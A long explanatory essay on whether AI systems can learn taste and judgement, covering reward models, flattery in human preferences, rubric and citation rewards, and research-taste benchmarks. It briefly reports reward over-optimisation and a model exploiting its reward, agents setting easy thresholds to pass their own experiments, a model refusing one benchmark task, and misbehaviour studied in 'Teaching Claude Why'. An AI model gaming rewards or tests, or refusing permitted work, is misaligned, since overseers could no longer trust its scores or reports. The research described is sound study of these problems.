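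A language model may score replies highly for things that matter little to a child, such as a cheerful opening. To check this, Cho and colleagues asked eight people with tutoring experience to rate 40 replies without knowing where they came from. The rank correlation between their average ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.71 overall, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness.

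Human tutors would therefore probably recognise the gain in caring too. The results for usefulness are harder to interpret because an inaccurate scorer tends to hide real differences, so the advice may have made replies more useful than the scores indicate. The 40 replies also varied widely in quality, and it is easier to tell a good reply from a bad one than to detect an average difference of half a point between two groups. They are also too few to show whether human tutors would have ranked the sets of advice in the same order.

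The results changed little when Grok 4 Fast scored the replies, so it is less likely that GPT-4o was merely favouring its own style, although both models might give higher scores to replies that contain praise. No child read any of the replies, so the experiment cannot show whether the advice would help anyone learn maths.

### Copied habits and missing cues

A model that learns from conduct will learn an expert's habits along with her skill. An experienced nurse may check a patient every two hours because she has noticed a change, and a new nurse may check just as often because she is nervous, but the record looks the same in both cases. Rossetti and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot always tell expert actions from inexperienced ones.

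Some habits are unfair as well as unhelpful. Suppose nurses check less often on patients who speak little English, because conversations with them take longer. A model could read the missing checks as a sign that these patients are well. Outcome labels would help correct this only if the model could tell which patients were affected and had seen enough of them deteriorate. The developers of CONCERN adjusted its scores for demographic biases, but could do so only for characteristics in the data.

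In the tutoring study, GPT-4o had data on which replies came from experts but not on whether those replies had helped. If experts praise wrong answers too readily, its advice will pass on that mistake. A reward model can pass on people's mistakes in the same way.

The tutoring study was also easier than most real work in that the model received the same few lines of text the experts replied to. A nurse sees the patient's face as well as his chart. A model given only the chart cannot learn to respond to his pallor, however many of her decisions it is trained on.

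CONCERN partly avoids this problem because the nurse's extra checks enter the record even when nobody records the pallor. The doctor can click on the icon and see that she has been checking more often, but he still has to go to the bedside, or ask her, to find out why.

Researchers could use the same checks to look for the missing cue. Whenever a nurse began to check a patient more often than the rules required, they could photograph that patient, with permission, and another with a similar chart whose nurse had kept to her routine. With enough pairs and a record of who later deteriorated, they could test whether a model can learn to detect the pallor from the photographs.

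## Whether taste and judgement can be made into a training objective

CONCERN's developers could train it on outcomes because hospitals record which patients deteriorate. Nobody keeps a similar record of which designs were elegant or which research questions were worth asking. A developer who wants a system to get better at design or at choosing research questions has to score its work some other way, usually by asking people what they prefer.

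Anthropic called its model Claude Opus 4.7 more "tasteful", and a spokesperson explained in Axios' *AI's taste test* that the model's work was closer to what an experienced practitioner would consider great. Taste in this sense is agreement with experts, which a developer can measure and train a system to increase. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can write down what the experts agree on.

### Why good judgement may not fit into rules

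In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell describes a kind person's knowledge as a sort of perceptual capacity. A kind person usually spares people's feelings, but not when someone else's rights matter more, so she has to recognise which fact is important in each situation. McDowell thinks it quite implausible that she could turn this knowledge into a set of principles. However carefully she drafted them, there would be cases in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong, and not necessarily because she had changed her mind.

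McDowell thinks people resist this conclusion because they assume that anyone who acts consistently must be following a rule that somebody could state. He replies that even "add 2" guides us only because we share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again. Pupils learn judgement from a few cases, "with some surrounding talk about why that is the thing to do", and then judge new cases on their own. If a teacher tried to write down everything her pupils had learned, her examples would have to end in "and so on", which helps only a reader who already knows how to continue.

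This is more an appeal to experience than a proof, and some philosophers think principles can do more. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (Furlan, 2024) uses W. D. Ross to represent the view that certain facts always count the same way, so that a promise, for example, is always a reason to do what you promised. Others deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) points out that a remark's being funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all. But Ross had no formula for settling every conflict between his principles, so on either view somebody has to judge the particular case.

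A learned model may not need principles. If the same facts always call for the same verdict, some function maps the facts to verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides generally agree that such a function is not a moral principle, because it may be enormously long and explain nothing. A neural network could approximate it anyway, so McDowell's argument, like the earlier regress argument, counts only against explicit rules. But McDowell also says pupils can learn from a few cases because they share a human nature and a way of life with their teachers, so a machine may still face Wittgenstein's problem of how to go on from a finite set of examples.

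### Turning choices into a score

People who can't state their standards can often still say which of two things is better. When nurses compare draft warnings about a patient, for example, a reward model gives each draft a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a nurse preferring draft A to draft B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. If the scores are equal, each draft has a 50% chance of being preferred. If 66% of nurses prefer A, the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 0.66/0.34, which is coincidentally also about 0.66. If 90% prefer A, the gap is about 2.2. Training is similar to that of the small network that learned the nurse's 20 signs. Each comparison raises the score of the chosen draft and lowers the other, and the change is larger when the model had given the chosen draft a lower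 probability.

The scores also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If 66% of nurses prefer A to B and 66% prefer B to C, the two score gaps add up to 1.33, and the model predicts that 79% will prefer A to C.

Now suppose that half the nurses always prefer a short warning and the other half always prefer one with every detail. Each nurse has a firm taste, but the two drafts win equally often overall, so the gap between their scores is zero. The reward model would learn the same thing if the nurses had chosen by tossing coins. If 60% of the nurses preferred short warnings, the gap would be 0.41, and a system trained hard enough to raise its score would write short warnings for everybody.

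Developers can avoid this by fitting separate scores to different groups, or to each person, if they have enough choices from each. *TIGER* (2026) and *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) aim to learn the research taste of individual scientists.

### How far people's choices are predictable

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* describes one of the larger studies of such choices. Prolific, which recruits people for research, asked 23,707 people in Britain and the United States to talk to two anonymous AI models about anything they liked and say which was better. By June 2026 the study covered 51 models, and people had picked a clear winner in 50,769 comparisons.

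Prolific's researchers tried to predict each choice from measurements of the answers' length, structure, quality and flattery. Their accuracy levelled off at about 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Having a language model read both conversations changed this by only about one percentage point, even when it also had the person's past reasoning.

The researchers then showed a language model which answers had won and asked it to explain why. It confidently gave reasons, for example that the winning answer had committed to a recommendation. The researchers turned these reasons into new measurements and had a model score the conversations again without seeing which answers had won. Adding these scores made the predictions 1.4 points worse. The reasons were rationalisations, which people also risk giving when they explain their own choices.

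The 66% ceiling may arise because people choose partly at random when two answers are about equally good. If the scores in every pair differed by 0.66, even a reward model that knew all the scores exactly would predict only 66% of choices. People may instead respond consistently to something the researchers did not measure, such as how well the advice fitted their situation. The ceiling therefore doesn't show that a third of taste is beyond machines. Prolific plans to give the same people the same comparisons twice. If they often reverse their own choices, much of the unpredicted third is noise.

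Developers who suspect that their raters have different tastes can't easily use background to group them. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in how people judged.

People mostly preferred useful answers, but they also rewarded flattery. Longer answers had no advantage. Across all the comparisons, an answer one standard deviation more flattering than its rival had 33% higher odds of winning. More than half of that effect reflected differences between the models, and the figure fell to 12% once Prolific adjusted for each model's overall strength. The corresponding figures for usefulness were 49% before the adjustment and 28% after it.

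Taking logarithms turns these odds into differences in score. A reward model that learned the pooled effects would score 1.4 standard deviations of flattery about the same as one of usefulness. If it learned the adjusted effects, it would take about 2.2 standard deviations of flattery to match one of usefulness. Usefulness still counts for more, but adding praise may be easier for a system than giving better advice. Prolific did not train a system on these choices, and it found that newer models were no more flattering than older ones.

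People were also slightly less likely to choose the answer whose confidence better matched the evidence. This is especially a problem for weak signals, because an honest warning about a weak signal has to sound uncertain. A system trained to please these people could learn to sound sure that a patient is deteriorating, or to leave the signal out.

### Training on designers' choices

Experts may have better taste than the general public, but they don't always agree with one another. For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) recruited ten professional designers in two groups of five. The designers compared posters, logos and other images from four AI image generators, using nine criteria such as typography and colour harmony. For each criterion, five designers judged every pair of images for 80 briefs.

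Nine existing judges and scoring programs agreed with the majority of designers on between 49.9% and 54.3% of pairs, so they were barely better than guessing. A small model trained on the designers' choices agreed on 61.1% of the pairs held back for testing. Its accuracy depended little on how far the designers agreed among themselves:

| How the five designers voted | Share of all pairs | Small model's accuracy |
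|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 36% | 60% |
| 3–2 | 47% | 60% |

Zhu and colleagues compare the model's 61% with a ceiling of 74%, how often the average designer sided with the majority. This makes the model look worse than it was, because each designer's own vote helped decide the majority. Five designers tossing coins would have sided with the majority 69% of the time. Comparing each designer with only the other four, and counting ties as half, gives about 60%. The small model therefore predicted the panel roughly as well as one more designer probably would have. It did a little worse than a designer on clear cases. When four designers agreed, the fifth joined them about 71% of the time, while the model was right on only 65% of the unanimous pairs.

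The existing judges had not seen any of these designers' choices. The six language models among them were all open models with at most 33 billion parameters, much weaker than the leading systems of 2026. These models also had a strong bias towards one position, and kept choosing the same side in 44% to 87% of pairs when the researchers swapped the two images. The experiment shows that a model can learn something from designers' choices that these judges lacked, but it does not show that the best current models lack it.

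The researchers also looked for groups of designers with incompatible tastes by counting cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They found no more cycles than chance would produce. This test would not detect two groups with exactly opposite rankings, because the larger group would win every vote and there would be no cycles. However, a panel split three to two in this way would have an average rank correlation of −0.2, and the real averages were between 0.10 and 0.22. The designers therefore shared some taste, though not much.

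The experts agreed most about whether the text in an image matched the brief and least about colour harmony. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because typography has clearer rules. If so, experts' choices may provide the weakest training signal on the questions where rules help least.

### Written rubrics

Some developers replace choices with a rubric, a list of criteria for marking a piece of work. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) describes using rubrics to train Faraday, an AI agent that reproduces results from scientific papers. Faraday receives a paper with one graph removed and has an hour to repeat the experiment behind it, often on a smaller scale. An agent could fake a convincing graph, so its marks have to depend on how it got the result.

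Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a separate rubric for each task. Among other things, the rubrics covered how well the new graph matched the original, whether the experiment tested what the paper described, and whether the agent had cheated. GPT-5.5 then inspected the agent's work, ran the code if necessary, and gave marks. Reinforcement learning trained Faraday to earn higher marks.

The researchers also asked 20 people who had PhDs or were studying for them to rank attempts by their own judgement of what makes a good replication. The rank correlation between two people was 0.30, so they put about 65% of pairs in the same order. The rubric judge and a person agreed on about 60% of pairs, while two runs of the judge agreed on about 83%. These figures may understate agreement on ordinary tasks, because the researchers had picked the tasks on which the rubric judge and a simpler AI judge disagreed most.

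The rubric mainly made the marking more consistent. Dawes's formulas also gained from consistency, but he could check them against what happened to students and patients. The rubric could be checked only against the opinions of people who often disagreed. The rubric judge scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which Faraday had trained on, and on 60% of new tasks from other sciences. People preferred Faraday's work to that of both other models in 29 of 41 cases, but Falck and colleagues had chosen cases where the rubric judge had already scored Faraday much higher. They say this comparison cannot show whether people would prefer Faraday on average.

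A rubric leaves out whatever its writer did not think to include. Writing a new rubric for each task reduces this problem, since the criteria can fit the particular experiment. But the result then depends on the judgement of the rubric's writer, which in this case was another AI model.

### Checkable answers and citations

Developers can train a model without relying on human opinion if a program can check its answers. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose final stage of training used only such problems, so that its developers would not need a reward model whose errors might distort the training. This works well for code that must pass a test or a proof that must be valid, but checking that a proof is valid does not show whether it was worth looking for.

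Experiments can be checked too, but this often takes a lot of resources. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to train a system to propose better ways of developing language models. Testing every proposal would have meant training a model each time, so the researchers had another language model predict how much each proposal would help, based on records of past experiments, and used that prediction as the reward.

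In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to pick the more cited of two papers from their titles and abstracts. They used 720,341 pairs in which both papers came from the same field and period but one had many more citations. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The model also became better at predicting which of two conference papers had received higher marks from reviewers. A version trained only on computer science also improved at judging physics and mathematics papers. The models had evidently learned something about what researchers value.

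Tong and colleagues then used a smaller model of this kind as a reward model to train a system that proposes research ideas. Three other language models compared the system's ideas with those it produced before training, and a majority preferred the new ideas in 81.5% of cases. But when the reward model had no training on citations, the figure was still 73.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the system to score well with a language model, and the judges were language models too. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the ideas may have become more appealing without becoming more likely to succeed.

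Citation counts also miss good work that other scientists overlook. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as its expected number of citations. By that definition, the physicists who ignored the paper Collins sent them helped to make it unimportant. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential only after years with few citations, and suggest modelling how citations change over time. That would help with papers whose value scientists eventually recognise, but not with good papers they never follow up.

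### When a higher score makes the work worse

Any of these scores can start out useful and become misleading as training continues. As a system learns to get high scores from a reward model, more of its output is unlike the examples people compared to train the reward model, and high scores increasingly come from the reward model's mistakes. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a language model's answers are optimized against an imperfect proxy for human judgement. They could not ask people to judge every answer, so they used one large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then used those as proxies to improve the language model's answers. The proxy score kept rising, but the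 large model's score rose at first and then fell.

In the simplest method, the language model writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The more answers it can choose from, the further its output moves from what it would normally write. Gao and colleagues measured this distance, d, and found that the change in the true score closely followed

d × (α − β × d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the results. The α term is the initial benefit of following the proxy, and the β term is the growing cost of its errors. The true score peaks when d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, all the improvement has gone, even though the proxy score has never been higher. Larger proxies trained on more comparisons generally held up better.

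The "true" scores in this experiment came from another model, so scores from real people might not follow such a neat curve. The result still gives developers good reason to stop training early or collect new comparisons as the system changes. Developers of the system that drafts warnings about patients would need to keep asking nurses whether the warnings are still useful, because the reward model's scores alone would not show when they had become unreliable.

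Models sometimes learn to exploit the reward right away. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that a model first trained only with reinforcement learning to pick the better of two research ideas consistently exploited the reward and produced incomplete reasoning. The researchers addressed this by training the model on examples of complete scientific arguments before using reinforcement learning.

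### Teaching the reasons as well as the cases

Unlike McDowell's pupils, who hear why something is the right thing to do, a reward model trained on choices learns only which option people picked. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic used older Claude models to test whether explanations help stop a model from misbehaving when it faces an ethical dilemma itself.

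Training on cases that resembled the researchers' test improved the model's score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people about their dilemmas worked much better, reducing the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though the training was about other people's situations. Training on documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

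These results fit McDowell's account of how people learn, since the reasons carried over to new situations better than close copies of the test did. But they do not show that those reasons are a complete set of rules. The experiments concerned misconduct, which is usually easier to recognise than poor taste, so the same method might work less well for a system that has to judge designs or research ideas.

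Anthropic has not found a general solution either. Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, but in December 2026 the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, wrote that such training "often generalizes poorly". The team said that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A system that has learned good judgement from one set of cases may therefore lack it in a situation its developers did not think to include in training.

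## Whether an evaluation can show that a system has good judgement

Good judgement on one set of cases may not carry over to another, so developers have to test whether it does. Research taste is especially hard to test, because a research direction can take years to produce results, and nobody sees what would have happened if the researcher had chosen another one.

AI companies have a practical reason to test whether a system has good judgement. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a May 2026 report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, on the risks from AI agents inside four leading companies. METR found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

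Four benchmarks published in 2026 measure research taste. Their designers had to decide what would make an answer correct, and they decided differently.

### Predicting which training run will win

*ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo et al., 2026) tests the kind of hunch a machine-learning researcher has before running an experiment. Each of its 500 questions describes an artificial dataset and three recipes for training a small neural network on it. A recipe specifies the network's architecture, such as its number of layers, and the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts its weights. The test-taker must predict which recipe will do best on new data. Ren and colleagues found the answers by running every recipe ten times from different random starting points, and kept a question only if the winner's worst run beat every run of both rivals.

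Ten machine-learning researchers each answered 50 of the questions and averaged 51%. The table compares the best of them with some of the models.

| | All questions | Only the architecture differs | Only the optimiser differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% | 58% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76% | 61% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 38% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 52% | 70% |
| Best researcher | 66% | 64% | 75% |
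| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Some of these right answers are luck. Ren and colleagues suggest treating a test-taker as knowing a share *a* of the answers and guessing the rest, so that with *k* options

accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*) / *k*.

This formula fitted the results of four models well when the number of options varied. It puts the share of answers known at about 64% for the top models, about half for the best researcher and about a quarter for the average researcher.

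The best researcher beat every model on the architecture questions, but answered only 22 of them and got 14 right. One fewer correct answer would have lowered the score to 59%, below Claude Opus 5's. The gap between the researcher and GPT-6 Astra is less likely to be luck. Architecture seems to be a weakness of the models, since the much older GPT-4o also did better than Astra on these questions.

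Reasoning for longer hardly helped the models. On a fixed set of 50 questions, they wrote more detailed discussions but usually gave the same answer. Giving the models ten worked examples did not reliably help either. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models rely on something more like intuition than a science they can reason with.

Even so, people can write much of this intuition down. Ren and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 answer new questions and state the principles behind its answers, then raised or lowered each principle's rating according to the results. One principle is that in short training runs, the best optimiser tends to be the one that moves the weights furthest without becoming unstable. Adding the 20 highest-rated principles to GPT-4o's prompt raised its accuracy on 50 questions from 53% to 68%. Adding them to Claude Opus 5's prompt did not improve its accuracy, presumably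 because it had already learned them.

The researchers also built an explicit decision rule, which got 78% of the 500 questions right, slightly more than any model. They developed it on the benchmark's own questions, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones. The rule and the models may also get different questions right. Even so, a high score on this benchmark is not evidence of knowledge that nobody can state.

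The most revealing test kept the same three recipes and changed only the dataset, using pairs of datasets on which different recipes won. Anyone who ignores the data can be right about at most one dataset in each pair, so can score at most 50%. Four models, including the two best, scored between 46% and 50% on 52 such pairs, and changed their answer in only 6% to 23% of them. In a second set of 25 pairs, Claude Opus 5 never changed its answer. GPT-6 Astra, reasoning for as long as it could, got both datasets right in 12% of pairs, compared with 11% for guessing.

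The models had evidently learned which recipes usually win and made little use of the data they were given. Similarly, a nurse who worried about every patient over 80 would do better than chance across a hospital, but she would not notice that one of them had turned pale since yesterday.

Ren and colleagues kept only questions with clear winners, so the benchmark doesn't test close contests, where a small advantage is easy to mistake for noise. The networks are tiny, and none trains for more than 2,048 steps, so a good score may not carry over to the large models that AI companies train.

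### Reaching a result with fewer experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines taste by how much computation it saves, so a researcher who matches an expert's result with half the computation has twice the expert's taste. The definition covers designing experiments and interpreting their results, but not choosing the problem.

Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark has eight tasks in AI research, which they keep secret so that no model can train on them. In an example task they published but did not use in the benchmark, the researcher must choose training text for a small language model from a large pool of raw web pages in nine languages. The system being tested only proposes experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same one for every participant, runs the experiments on a single graphics processor for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human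 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

Suppose the best expert reaches their final score after 40 hours of computing, and a model reaches the same score after 20. The model's multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the model instead finishes with a lower score, which the expert had passed after ten hours, its multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn average these multipliers over repeated runs and tasks. A direct comparison doesn't count any improvement beyond the expert's best score, so they compare the newest models with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, and convert the result.

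Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because a model's multiplier often varied enormously between tasks, so a different set of tasks could give a very different figure. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks, though excluding that task for everyone barely changed its result. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

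Models' efficiency has improved much faster than their final results. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, relative to the experts', have doubled only about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up.

One could object that the benchmark measures optimisation rather than taste. Each task is scored, and a system can score well without having an original idea. Jaffe and Sherburn's results partly support this objection. They had a language model compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature, and it found none with a genuinely new component. Most of the stronger submissions combined known methods, and the weaker ones mostly adjusted the settings of a standard one. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the progress so far to "shallow and moderate optimization".

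However, the human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% adjusted a standard method, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one. Forty hours of computing is also too little to try every idea, so participants have to judge which experiments are worth running. Such judgement is part of what researchers mean by taste, even if not the part they most admire.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tried hiding the scoring method on four tasks and giving the models only a general description of the goal. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the comparison favoured the experts, who had worked with the score visible. Still, the drop suggests that much of the models' advantage depends on someone telling them what counts as progress.

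The models also had trouble telling small improvements from noise. Two training runs with identical settings can give slightly different scores. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human participants began by measuring this variation and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. Telling real improvements from noise is a basic skill in handling weak signals, and a model can evidently get good scores without it.

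More thinking helped on these tasks, unlike in *ArchitectureIQ*. Opus 5.0's multiplier rose across four levels of reasoning effort, although the last increase could be due to chance. At the highest level, the model often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result and decided in advance what would make it abandon an experiment. Reasoning may be more useful when the model can keep correcting it against new results.

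### Agreeing with other researchers

Many questions in AI safety have no measurable score, and no quick experiment can show which of two projects will do more to make future AI systems safe. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) therefore used researchers' opinions as the standard in *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?*, which is unrelated to the study of designers with the same name.

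Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and asked ten AI safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. A model is correct if it prefers the same proposal as that researcher.

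Claude Fable 5 was correct on 60% of the pairs. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so it did only slightly better than chance, and nearly all the other models could have been guessing. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues took scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher who set the answer. Their scores matched that answer 77% of the time.

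Much of this agreement comes from how the benchmark's designers selected the pairs. Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion, and those who had talked to different partners agreed 49% of the time afterwards. Agreement rose only for judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident, from 59% to 68%, and rose further when Baig and colleagues required a gap of two points. The 77% therefore describes people's agreement on unusually clear cases, and experts might do little better than chance on an ordinary pair.

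In a LessWrong discussion of the benchmark, one reader objected that the human researchers had discussed the proposals but the models had not. One of the benchmark's authors agreed that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals. However, he expected a good reasoning model to benefit more from extra thinking time than from a simulated discussion. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, but most models did not improve. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which is very little time to judge a four-month project.

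The gap between people and models also depends on a few proposals. Four of the 50 proposals in the benchmark each appear in ten pairs. Without those four, the researchers' figure on the remaining 52 pairs is about 70% and Fable 5's is 62%. The wording of the question mattered too. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict what the researchers thought, but 62% when asked for its own opinion.

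A benchmark like this rewards insight only where the researchers have it. If their answers were right for 80 of every 100 pairs, a judge who always recognised the better proposal would score 80%, while one who always agreed with the researchers, even when they were wrong, would score 100%. One researcher set about 40% of the answers in this benchmark. On 16 pairs, most of the other researchers' scores favoured the proposal that the benchmark counts as wrong.

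The recorded discussions give some idea of what the researchers' agreement reflects. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the disagreements by cause. About 37% came from misreading, confusing text, unclear instructions or ignorance of earlier work, which careful discussion can often correct. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work. Experiments might eventually settle these disagreements, but two researchers who agree today may both be wrong. A further 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality, where there may be no correct answer for a model to find.

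The benchmark therefore measures consensus, which contains an unknown amount of insight. A model that accurately predicted experienced researchers' opinions could still save them time by sorting proposals. But its score could not show that it would recognise a good idea that most of them would reject.

### Forecasting one's own experiments

Kanke tested whether AI agents can judge their own ideas for experiments. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, working either alone or as a team. The agent set a threshold for each experiment's result, estimated the probability that the result would pass it, and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were. A separate system then ran nearly all of the 415 experiments, including those the agents had ranked last.

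Kanke scored the forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the experiment passes and 0.49 if it fails, so lower scores are better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the average pass rate, so they had some idea of what their experiments would show.

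A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the written plans, did about as well as the agent. The agent had also searched the literature and, in most cases, read the code, but there was no measurable sign that it learned anything more about the results from doing so. The comparison is like testing whether doctors know more about a patient than the chart contains, and here the agent seems not to have known more than was written down. Kanke cautions that the design may have contributed to this result, since every plan had to be complete enough for another system to carry out.

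The agents' choices were less impressive than their forecasts. Three language models judged the experiments afterwards, and their favourite matched the agent's first choice 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the agents often ranked first whichever experiment they had written down first, which tended to be an obvious idea, and Kanke found no evidence that their considered choices were any better than picking that one. The experiments the agents ranked first passed their thresholds 47% of the time, compared with 29% for those they ranked last.

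An agent can also improve its pass rate by setting itself easy tests. Four agents tested whether a model's own mistakes do more harm than random errors of the same size. All four results supported the idea, but only three agents passed, because they had predicted a difference of at least five percentage points and the fourth had predicted at least eight. Overall, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 25% of their sound experiments, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Astra and Sol had generally set stricter tests, and they proposed about two-thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in non-obvious ways.

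Forecasting accuracy alone is a poor measure of taste. An agent that proposed only experiments with predictable results could forecast them almost perfectly and learn nothing. Someone also has to judge which results are worth having, and Kanke used only language models for this. These judges had already seen the results, and two of the three were among the models being tested. No human researchers took part for comparison.

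### Answers from experiments and answers from people

Models outperformed the best human participants overall in *ArchitectureIQ* and *TasteVal*, where the answers came from experiments. They did worse than people on tests where other researchers supplied the answers. A developer who ran only one of these tests could reach very different conclusions about whether models have taste, depending on which test it was.

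One possible explanation is that models have learned more from problems with checkable answers, since developers can train them on such problems without asking anyone's opinion. In the LessWrong discussion, the benchmark's author says it is uncertain how well taste learned this way carries over to problems that are hard to check. Another is that people have an advantage when the standard is human opinion. The researchers behind the 77% figure came from the same small community as those who set the answers and had read the same instructions. The result of a small training run is also much easier to predict than the value of a safety project.

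Expert opinion and experimental results can disagree. Kanke describes two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues. In the first, researchers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In the second, researchers carried out ideas from the first study, and the model's advantage disappeared.

Researchers could separate these explanations by collecting opinions about a set of proposals and then carrying out all of them. But each proposal in the AI safety benchmark is meant to occupy two people for four months, so completing all 50 would take about 33 years of one person's work. Even then, someone would have to judge which findings mattered most. *TastyBench*, a benchmark from December 2025, avoided this work by measuring how quickly papers gathered citations, though its designers considered that a flawed measure.

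### What a good score can certify

If a system has correctly predicted the results of many experiments, a laboratory has good reason to use it for more experiments of the same kind, even if no one understands how it works. People trust an experienced nurse for similar reasons. But the evidence covers only the kind of case tested, so a model that is good at choosing optimisers for tiny networks may be of no use for a company's next large training run.

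An average score also doesn't show what the system is responding to. The best way to find out is to change one fact that ought to change the answer, as Ren and colleagues did with their datasets. A hospital could test a model meant to detect deterioration by comparing its risk scores for two patients with similar charts, only one of whom has turned pale. If the scores are the same, the model has not learned to use pallor, however accurate it is across the ward. In terms of the lens model, this tests the weight the system gives to a single cue.

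When only people can supply the answers to an evaluation, the score measures how often a system agrees with those people. Anyone reporting the score should also report how often the experts agreed with each other before the designers removed the difficult cases. If the experts agreed barely more often than chance, a low score is weak evidence that the system lacks judgement, and a high score may mean only that the system has learned to predict the answers of one particular group.

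A good score also loses some of its value once developers start selecting for it. The author in the LessWrong discussion expects companies to try different ways of training a model and keep those that do well on benchmarks like his. The evaluation then becomes partly a training objective, and models may improve at the test without improving at research. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret, which makes this harder. Ren and colleagues can generate new questions and run experiments to answer them, but a benchmark based on expert opinion needs experts to judge each new set of cases.

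## Whether intuition or machines do better on rare and unprecedented events

Researchers can test a nurse's worry or a model's predictions about training runs because they have many similar cases with known outcomes. They have hardly any such cases for nuclear attacks, new pandemics and oil embargoes. A person gets little chance to learn the signs of these events, and Kahneman and Klein considered an adequate chance to learn them one of the conditions for trusting an intuition. A model may have no examples of such an event in its training data.

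### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose an event happens in one case out of 10,000. A detector catches 80% of these events and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other cases. This is a very good detector, with a d′ of about 3.2. In a million cases, it catches 80 of the 100 real events, but it also raises 9,999 false alarms. The share of its alarms that are true is

80 ÷ (80 + 9,999) ≈ 0.8%,

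or about one in 126. Even if it caught every event, the share would still be just under 1%. For half the alarms to be true at the original hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 12,500.

The same arithmetic applies to a hunch. Suppose an experienced analyst has a bad feeling before 60% of real events and in 5% of other cases, which makes her about as good as the hypothetical nurse with a d′ of 2. Only about one in 830 of her bad feelings would be right. If she handled one case a day, she would see a real event about once in 27 years and have about 500 false hunches in between, so she would probably stop mentioning her hunches before a real event occurred.

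If a second, equally accurate detector with unrelated errors also raised the alarm, the chance of a real event would rise from 0.8% to about 39%. The second alarm would add little if both detectors made the same mistakes.

People can also easily seem wise by dismissing alarms. Someone who dismissed every alarm from the original detector would be right more than 99% of the time, but would also dismiss every alarm that signaled a real event.

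### Stanislav Petrov's reasons

The best-known person to dismiss such an alarm is Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, a siren went off and a red screen signalled the launch of an American missile. Within minutes the system had reported five launches. Petrov correctly told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. A satellite had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as a launch.

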